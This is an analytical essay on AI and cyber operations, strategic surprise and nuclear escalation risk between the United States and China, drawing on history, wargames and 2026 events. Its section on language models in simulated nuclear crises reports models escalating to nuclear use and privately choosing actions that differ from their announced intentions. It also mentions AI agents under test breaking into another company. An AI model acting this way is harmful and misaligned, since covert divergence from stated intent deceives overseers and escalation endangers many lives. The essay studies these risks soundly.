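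Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign and ban the accounts because the hackers were using its service. No company can do this when hackers run an open model on their own computers. Lee cites a Taiwanese security firm's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks with the help of DeepSeek and other open models. An increase in attacks does not always lead to more successful ones, and Chinese contractors had automated much of their search for targets before they had AI agents.

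AI models are also improving rapidly in tests of cyber skills. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every eight months. Practice networks are easier to attack than real ones because usually nobody is trying to catch the intruder. But by September 2026, Ferren and colleagues judged that AI could find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

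### AI in defence

Defenders had a success in October 2026, when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

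This fits the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, in which defenders find the flaws first. But PHP's developers can write one fix for everyone, and website owners can usually install it quickly, while operators of a power station may have to wait until they can safely shut the station down. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could require much larger repairs.

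AI could also change how long hackers keep their access. A commander has more reason to attack early if AI helps defenders find intruders sooner, and less reason if it helps hackers replace lost access quickly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists fleeting superiority and rapid regeneration among the features of cyber conflict. Faster preparation would also let a country begin planning an attack after a crisis had started, leaving the other side less time to notice. The Taiwan operation took only four days, but stealing personnel records is much easier than learning how to shut down a power grid.

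## How often strategic surprise has happened

The faster a country can prepare an attack, the less time its target has to notice. Advocates of fast deployment fear that a country behind in AI will be taken by surprise. They can cite famous surprises, but those are easier to remember than the attacks that governments spent decades preparing for and that never came.

A rival's weapon can surprise a government in three ways: the government may not know the weapon exists, may know about it but not when the rival will use it, or may know both but misjudge how much the weapon matters. Spies and satellites can uncover a hidden weapon, and forces on alert can guard against an attack on an unknown date. Neither helps much with the third kind of surprise, because the government already has the facts.

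### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American officials knew that Japan had aircraft carriers, and American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages. Officials thought war was close, but most expected it to start in South-East Asia. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) tries to explain how a government with so many warnings could be so unprepared.

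Wohlstetter argued that officials could not tell the important "signals" from the "noise", the conflicting or mistaken reports that reached them in the same weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* states that "there was as much noise as there were significant sounds." In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where in the harbour each warship was moored. The Americans deciphered the request two months before the attack, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in many other ports, so the request is an obvious clue only in hindsight. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, also blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watched for the dangers they found familiar.

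Noise is a serious problem because attacks are rare and most warning signs are false alarms. Suppose an enemy attacks in one week out of 500, or about once in ten years. A warning sign, such as a burst of radio traffic, has an 80 percent chance of appearing in the week of an attack, but it also appears in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. Over the 500 weeks, it will appear about 25 times for harmless reasons and at most once because of a real attack. An analyst who sees it should put the chance of an attack at only 3 percent.

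If a second, independent sign of equal reliability appears in the same week, the chance rises to 34 percent. But if both signs come from the same informant, the second adds almost nothing. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study of the Pearl Harbor case, accounts for whether signals are independent and treats the analyst's problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to prepare.

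### Warnings that leaders dismiss

The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst intelligence failures come mostly from the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". His later book *Surprise Attack* supports this with the examples of Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli conflicts.

China surprised the United States in Korea in 1950. American forces had picked up many signs that China was about to enter the war, and they picked up more as its troops arrived. According to War on the Rocks, General Douglas MacArthur and his staff accepted that China could intervene but took no action because they thought intervening would be irrational. Chinese troops then drove the American forces out of North Korea.

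Ignoring a warning can be reasonable, because calling up reserves is expensive and may provoke the enemy, and most warnings are not followed by an attack. Betts cites a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and supposedly said he had been wrong only twice.

A government also cannot solve the problem by always assuming the worst. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did that October, but no attack came in May. According to Betts, Chief of Staff David Elazar lost credibility over the false alarm and could not persuade colleagues when he was right in October.

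Betts and Wohlstetter describe different stages of the same process. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes judging a warning on whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the message reached the right people, and whether those people responded. A warning can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. American intelligence correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the strength of Ukraine's resistance surprised both Washington and Moscow, as the Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* notes.

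### From Sputnik to DeepSeek

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American press and public, but according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and President Eisenhower's administration all knew of the Soviet plan and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger that such accounts are sometimes meant to protect the agency's reputation (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017).

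Houghton thinks Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union had put a satellite in orbit first for reasons more political than technical, and that this knowledge may have blinded him to how the public would see Sputnik. Yet the National Security Council had noted in 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige. The White House therefore had warning of the launch and its likely effect, but misjudged how much it would matter.

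In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The New York Times reported in April that American intelligence had followed earlier flights of the weapon and seen preparations for this one, and that the Bush administration had decided not to raise the matter with Beijing beforehand. Officials had less idea how China would behave. China gave no notice and took 12 days to confirm the test, which left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Officials also knew more than the public about China's test of an orbital weapon in October 2026, since the Pentagon told Cook that the government was aware of it.

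In July 2021 a Chinese rocket carried a glide vehicle most of the way around the Earth before releasing it towards a target in China. The Pentagon later said the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres and lasted more than 100 minutes. The Financial Times revealed the test that October, citing sources who said it had surprised American intelligence. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called it "very close" to a Sputnik moment. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

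China had already shown a shorter-range glide missile in a 2019 parade, and the Soviet Union had fielded an orbital nuclear missile, without a glider, half a century earlier. American officials seem to have missed that China had combined the two. Such a weapon could approach from the south and avoid radars that face north. But China already had more ordinary nuclear missiles than American interceptors could reliably stop, so the new one changed the nuclear balance less than the headlines implied.

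DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as a leading American model on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at less than $6 million, excluding research and equipment. A week after the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call".

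DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had published a preview of its reasoning model two months before and a technical report with the cost figure in December. Investors missed the significance of both, then perhaps overrated it, since Nvidia's shares had passed their old level by the summer. The release still showed that China was closer to the American laboratories than many people in Washington had assumed.

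### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The most recent case concerns *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Militaries use it to protect orders and to check that a command to a satellite is genuine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed" because they lie in the underlying mathematics. They had told the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

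Governments had long expected to replace these systems because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The United States has approved *post-quantum* standards designed to resist such a computer. The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings* dates the start of the switch to around 2016. In June 2026 Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete it, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. But few people expected AI to find new weaknesses before a quantum computer that powerful existed.

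Nobody outside a small group can yet judge how much the weaknesses matter. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. The same day, it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them, and none had been approved for those networks.

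The two messages caused confusion. Bitcoin's price plunged, and an American official felt obliged to tell reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A cryptography researcher said such an NSA warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

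Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects what outsiders have worked out about the discovery. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's list that it may affect 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of cryptographic methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that nobody could carry out in practice. Soghoian says only people with access to secrets can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If the NSA did know, Washington was surprised that private companies had found them too.

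A strategic surprise, in the strict sense, is a shock that also changes the strategic position. None of the five cases from Sputnik to the cryptographic weaknesses clearly meets that definition, though the cryptographic weaknesses may yet do so. Washington expected Sputnik and China's 2007 anti-satellite test. China's 2021 hypersonic test and DeepSeek were less expected, but they changed the balance less than people first thought. Pearl Harbor and China's entry into the Korean War do qualify, and in both cases the surprise was an attack by forces already known to exist.

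### Three false alarms

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. Politicians called this the *missile gap*, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. Estimates of the number of Soviet missiles rose quickly and then fell sharply.

| Date | Source of the number | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
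| December 1957 | US intelligence | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | US intelligence | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1962 at the latest |
| 1959 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | Up to 1,500 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence | 10 to 25 launchers |

*Missile gap*, an encyclopaedia article, puts the real number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles at four, including prototypes. The Soviet Union could still do terrible damage to American cities, but the State Department's text of the September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* concluded that most Soviet strength against the United States lay in bombers and submarines.

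The CIA (1975) blamed the mistaken belief in a "missile gap" on an "information gap of major proportions". Spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed that information gap in late 1961. Sputnik had shown that the Soviet Union could build a large rocket, but not how many it would build. Politics then made the error worse. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, which is fair but also favorable to the agency.

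In January 2001, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that the United States was an attractive target for a "Space Pearl Harbor". Rumsfeld, who often recommended Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, became secretary of defense nine days later. Al-Qaeda made a surprise attack on the United States that September, using hijacked airliners. Nearly 26 years after the commission's warning, nobody has launched a crippling attack on American satellites.

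The commission was right that American satellites were vulnerable, as China demonstrated in 2007, but a rival's ability to attack them did not mean that it would. The commission also wanted presidents to have the option of putting weapons in space, which gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about American intentions.

The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress in 1991 of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a disastrous attack on computer networks, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in 2012. No such attack has happened, although China's Volt Typhoon intrusions show that it is preparing for one. War on the Rocks' *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* accepts that cyberattacks so far have mostly been subversion or spying. It argues that this record is a poor guide to the future, because in a worse political climate an enemy might try a disabling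 attack in the hope of a quick victory.

There has been no catastrophic cyberattack in the 35 years since 1991, which is some evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk had been 10 percent every year, the chance of getting through all 35 years without an attack would be less than 3 percent, so the risk was almost certainly below 10 percent. At 5 percent a year, that chance would be 17 percent, and at 2 percent a year it would be 49 percent. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of 2 percent a year, which is uncomfortably high. It also provides little evidence about a war over Taiwan, because there hasn't been one.

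Most of these warnings had no date, which makes them hard to judge. Without a time limit, such as five years, a forecast of an attack can't be proved wrong, so an official can keep repeating it throughout a career.

### Why counting surprises exaggerates the danger

Historians study surprise attacks that happened, because these leave much more evidence, such as wreckage, inquiries and memoirs, than attacks that a rival planned and abandoned. War Room, a US Army War College website, introduced an interview with Betts by noting that intelligence successes, such as thwarted attacks, are far more numerous than failures but attract less attention. Ikani likewise finds that researchers concentrate on isolated failures.

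The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has 200 tense episodes with its rival, and the rival plans an attack in 20 of them.

| What happens | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Attack planned, no warning, attack goes ahead | 5 |
| Attack planned, leaders ignore a warning, attack goes ahead | 3 |
| Attack planned, leaders act on a warning, attack goes ahead anyway | 3 |
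| Attack planned, leaders act on a warning, rival calls it off | 9 |
| No attack planned, but analysts give a warning | 18 |
| No attack planned and no warning | 162 |

Of the 11 attacks that went ahead, eight were surprises, or 73 percent. But the rival achieved surprise in only 40 percent of the attacks it planned, and in 4 percent of all the episodes. Someone who reads only the history of attacks will therefore think that surprise is the normal result and that tense episodes usually end in a surprise attack.

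Counting only false alarms misleads in the opposite direction, by making analysts look wrong more often than they were. Analysts gave 33 warnings in this example, and no attack followed 27 of them, or about four in five. In nine of those 27 cases, the analysts were right, but the rival gave up its plan to attack because it had lost the advantage of surprise. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim on the same paradox, that a successful warning can make its own prediction false.

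Nobody can calculate how often strategic surprise happens from well-known cases such as Sputnik and DeepSeek, because those cases are well known for having shocked people. Calculating a useful rate would require a list of every time one country had a chance to surprise the other, and both governments keep much of that information secret. The publicly known cases are also mostly ones in which the United States was surprised. China has had shocks too, such as the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999, but its government publishes far less about what it failed to foresee.

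### Does AI make surprise likelier?

A government is easier to surprise when it has to guess what its rival's software can do. Sometimes even the developers do not know, because an AI model may acquire a dangerous ability during ordinary training that they may discover only when they test for it. As far as is publicly known, the cryptographic findings came from private companies, not the NSA's mathematicians. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and it might not report them.

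Washington has responded by trying to learn of such discoveries sooner. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, and that the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at important findings. Anthropic's pause began in October, which suggests that officials knew something well before the public did. The rule would reduce the American government's risk of surprise, but it would not cover discoveries in Chinese laboratories, and Beijing would know less about what American models had found.

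Commercial incentives make surprise less likely in AI, because companies release their models and advertise what they can do to attract customers. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and American engineers could test it within hours. Militaries disclose far less about new missiles. A state is more likely to be surprised by a model that its rival never releases.

AI can also help analysts with Wohlstetter's problem. In the earlier calculation, a sign that appeared in 5 percent of ordinary weeks meant only a 3 percent chance of attack. If software screened out enough harmless cases to cut that 5 percent to 1 percent, without missing more of the real ones, the same sign would mean a 14 percent chance. That might be enough for a government to look harder or put a few units on alert.

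But the software would have to learn from past surprise attacks, and there have been very few. It might also suffer from the poverty of expectations that Schelling described, because its training data would contain no examples of a new type of attack. An enemy who knew how the software worked could rehearse an attack so often that the signs of one came to look normal.

AI offers even less help with the problem that concerns Betts. MacArthur's staff had the signals and explained them away. Leaders could easily dismiss a computer's estimate of a 14 percent chance of war, and after several alerts without an attack, they might trust the software as little as Israel's commanders trusted Elazar. If they trusted it too much, they could mistake an exercise for an attack. AI will probably reduce surprise most where signs are plentiful and a false alarm does little harm, such as when a satellite leaves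 its usual orbit.

### What governments did after a surprise

Shocks have usually led to faster deployment within months and to restraint only after years, if at all. In 1958, the year after Sputnik, the United States created NASA and the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, and hurried to build its first spy satellites. Late that year, American and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss preventing surprise attacks but reached no agreement. The Outer Space Treaty came in 1967, ten years after Sputnik.

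False alarms can speed up deployment as much as real surprises. Kennedy accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in March 1961, six months before a new intelligence estimate showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Kennedy had other reasons to want them, including their ability to survive an attack, so fear of a missile gap does not explain the whole build-up. But that fear made caution politically difficult while the United States was ahead.

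The shocks from China had mixed results. In 2008, 13 months after the Chinese anti-satellite test, the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites, officially to keep toxic fuel from reaching the ground. China kept testing anti-satellite missiles but has not destroyed another satellite. After China's 2021 test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to explore talks on strategic stability, which produced little. Trump's 2025 order for Golden Dome listed hypersonic weapons among the threats it was meant to stop. DeepSeek's success made Chinese models more attractive to the PLA, which soon asked for systems that used them, while the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek.

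The cryptographic findings led to both speed and restraint within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Better encryption does not threaten anyone's satellites or missiles, so this haste need not alarm a rival, although Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could knock important systems out of service.

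The NSA asked American companies to pause, but China agreed to no restraint of its own. In their joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Beijing also has reason to doubt that the pause is purely protective, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as defending American ones.

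## Whether automation would make a crisis harder to stop

Automation could leave leaders less time to find out what has happened after a surprise. This would be most dangerous if a satellite or network failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, because the failure might be an accident, a limited attack or the first move in a nuclear war.

### From a failed satellite to a nuclear alert

Analysts worry about a scenario that begins when an American satellite stops responding or a command network goes down. At first nobody knows why, because a fault, a debris strike and an attack can look much alike. The lost system also served nuclear forces, so officials have to consider the worst explanation. Meanwhile, software built to react quickly recommends or carries out a response before anyone has found the cause.

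Software might respond by moving other satellites to safety, cutting a network's outside connections or advising commanders to disperse their aircraft. These steps are defensive, but the other side may take them for preparations to attack. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned with a co-author in Defense One (2021) about even routine satellite moves. If a repositioned satellite came close to another country's nuclear command satellite during a conventional war, that country might think an attack had begun. A satellite that dodged automatically could cause the same alarm.

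An intruder in a network does not have to be working for a government. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI agents being tested at an American company broke into another company in July 2026.

Whether leaders learn the cause of a failure in time depends on how fast they investigate and how fast they respond. Suppose investigators need six hours on average to find the cause, and are equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search. The table uses invented times to show the chance that they find it before the response, and how that chance changes if AI cuts the average search to one hour.

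| Response comes after | Cause known, six-hour search | Cause known, one-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 63% |
| 1 minute | 0.3% | 2% |

If automation cuts the response time from 12 hours to one but doesn't speed up the search for the cause, the chance that leaders know the cause before they respond falls from 86 to 15 percent. If the search also becomes six times as fast, the chance is still only 63 percent. Leaders who use AI for the search but still take 12 hours to respond would almost always know what they were responding to.

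### An attack on an early-warning satellite

Nuclear and non-nuclear forces share some satellites and networks, so a country that strikes these to win a conventional war could also damage its opponent's nuclear command system. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks". Non-nuclear weapons have become better at reaching nuclear command systems, while cost-cutting after the Cold War left the United States with fewer back-ups. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) points out that many of these systems are in space or far from any likely battlefield, so an attack on them could widen a regional war.

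Early-warning satellites warn of nuclear attacks and also alert missile defences to conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack one of these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. Some Chinese strategists recommend this, according to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The article also cites an American general who acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single satellite could end continuous monitoring of enemy launches.

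In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) identify two ways Washington might react badly. It might believe that China had blinded it to launch nuclear weapons, an error they call *misinterpreted warning*. Or it might understand that China was fighting a conventional war but fear losing its ability to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. American plans for limiting damage involve finding and destroying the enemy's nuclear missiles, which requires working satellites, so Washington might feel it had to act while it still could.

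In either case, the United States might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on command and warning systems.

American attacks could frighten Beijing in a similar way. China has long worried that the United States might destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike. If American forces hit a radar or network that served both conventional and nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders might think a first strike had begun. They could disperse their mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington might then mistake the dispersal for preparations to launch.

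No country has destroyed another's satellite in a war, so this argument relies on reasoning about what leaders might think. The danger from losing one satellite may also be shrinking. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) reports that General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, has asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Spreading it that widely would make each loss less alarming. But if the 400 also served conventional forces, almost any attack on them would affect the nuclear system.

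### Software that confirms an attack

The American military requires two different sources, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. If it lost the satellites, it would have to find another source, wait or relax the rule.

China has built both kinds of sensor so that it can retaliate before incoming warheads explode. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, suspect that China has no firm rule requiring both kinds to confirm an attack. Researchers linked to the PLA have instead worked on software that merges data from several sensors into a single assessment. Some Chinese analysts think AI could separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

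Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single warning can be more accurate than either sensor, yet less safe than requiring both sensors to detect an attack separately. Suppose satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. A country that relied on either alone would have three or four false alarms a year. If it waited for both to agree, it would have one about every 27 years. Software that gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 would give a tenth as many as either sensor, but that would still be one about every three years.

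Requiring separate confirmation also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of them, both will detect only about 90 percent. Chinese researchers may be more concerned about such misses. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed detections.

Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation itself. In 2021 a writer in PLA Daily used the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against doing so. A person would therefore probably make the final decision, but might have only a few minutes and a single high-confidence assessment from a machine to base it on. Richter and Tom concede that China's secrecy makes its actual rules hard to judge.

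### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

People who fear losing control of their nuclear weapons might use them early. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with a wargame of 580 players in 115 teams. The players included experts on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity as well as students.

Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons temporarily. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and others were in both situations or neither.

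| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon, no weakness | 41% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness, no cyberweapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second, only teams with the cyberweapon did. Players who knew that their command system was vulnerable mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. This counts against the idea, suggested by Schneider's earlier work on digital dependence, that fear of a disabling attack makes leaders strike first.

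Overconfidence was the greater danger. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 of them with a cyberweapon, often alongside air strikes or other attacks. More than 30 percent of the teams that had no cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

Many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to junior commanders or to machines. One team told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after a successful cyberattack on the command system, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. A commander under such orders who mistook a computer fault for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

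Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon more effective than a real one would probably be. The teams had no live opponent, and 71 percent of the players were American. The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each, so the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons was about six teams. The contrast between teams with and without the cyberweapon is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

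### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have put AI models in the leaders' place, though the models they tested are now long out of date. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

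In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer language models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

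| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

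Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. An unexplained satellite failure would create similar confusion. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, after it had already chosen a severe nuclear escalation. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents did the most harm when a side had already escalated so far that one error was enough to start an all-out war.

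GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A military that tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the difference.

The length of the games could explain much of why the models used nuclear weapons far more often than the people in Schneider's game, where only 9 percent of teams used them in the second scenario. Each of those teams made one plan, while Payne's games often lasted more than ten turns. A team with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at every decision would use them at least once in 61 percent of games with ten decisions, which is close to GPT-5.2's rate.

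Simulations like Payne's can show how a particular model responds to particular instructions. They may therefore help a military that wants its officers to consult a model find flaws such as GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines. But they cannot show how often governments would use nuclear weapons, partly because a model does not risk losing its own cities. Payne's games also always produced a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. Real leaders have colleagues who can stop them. In Schneider's wargame, one team impeached its head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

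### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the United States in a simulated Taiwan crisis that CSIS organised, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* describes a game set in the summer of 2027. It began with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively cut Taiwan off, and the players did not know whether China wanted to apply pressure, impose a blockade or invade. Some cyberattacks immediately disrupted American transport, while others seemed to preserve access for later.

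Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Red Kraken first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. It then targeted shipping companies' software and finally the data that people and AI systems used to plan deliveries.

Attacks on data are the most relevant to automation. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers cyberattacks that exploit trust in data the most likely to cause escalation. Everyone can see when a port's computers go down, but a planning tool working from false information can send troops or supplies to the wrong place while appearing to function normally.

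The exercise is weaker evidence of how well AI would attack, because Red Kraken could respond to the Americans' choices, which gave it a large advantage. If each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each target, an attacker who can see this needs only five tokens to win a target, so it can win four. A person could work this out by hand.

The war game also reveals little about escalation. The players had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse, but they played in private, and CSIS's published account omits their decisions. Rep. Michael McCaul, who took part, concluded that the United States must gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). A lead might have helped the Americans protect their ports, but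 they still would not have known whether Beijing meant to invade.

### Reasons a crisis might stay under control

The historical record is more reassuring than the simulations. Schneider and colleagues report that case studies, experiments and wargames have produced little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence in a crisis. These operations give leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. In the first scenario of their own wargame, 40 percent of teams launched cyberattacks on military targets, and none used nuclear weapons.

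This is good evidence about the kinds of cyberattack governments have carried out. But governments tend to choose operations they expect a rival to tolerate, so the record probably makes cyberattacks in general look safer than they are. It also contains no known case of one nuclear power disabling another's nuclear command system during a war between them. Schneider (2026) complains that much writing on that danger rests on guesses about what cyberweapons can do and how leaders would react.

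Network design also affects the danger. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many points with several routes between them, which would make an attacker less sure of success. In the wargame, players who were unsure of their own systems held back, so uncertainty about an attack's effects might also restrain the attacker. Merging all sensor data in one AI system would make an attacker more sure of success, unless the military using it kept separate ways of checking it.

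AI could also give leaders more time. Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe technologies that might reveal an enemy's movements, or even its plans, before early-warning satellites detected a launch. A day's notice of a missile unit leaving its base would be more useful than processing an alarm a few minutes faster. But earlier warning helps only if leaders use the extra time to investigate. If they immediately disperse their own missiles, the rival's software may detect the movement and recommend that the rival disperse its missiles too.

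Kempkey and colleagues write that Cold War proxy conflicts never led to war between the great powers partly because decisions took hours and the powers communicated directly. They expect AI to speed up decisions, but they think AI tools for managing crises could offset some of the added risk.

Militaries can also choose which responses to automate. If software disconnects a computer because of a false alarm, a technician can find the fault and reconnect it, and the rival may never notice. Moving a satellite uses fuel and may alarm the operators of nearby satellites, but its own operator can explain the move and reverse it. If software attacked a Chinese missile launcher by mistake, however, Beijing would have to decide how to respond even if Washington admitted the error within the hour.

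## Which limits have held, and what would make new ones last

A government that blames faulty software for an attack needs its rival to believe the explanation, which is easier if both have kept earlier promises. The United States and China have made few promises about networks, satellites or AI. Most are statements by leaders rather than treaties, so no inspectors check them and no court enforces them.

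### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Hackers had recently taken the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel agency, and the pledge would not have forbidden this, because the records were useful to spies rather than businesses.

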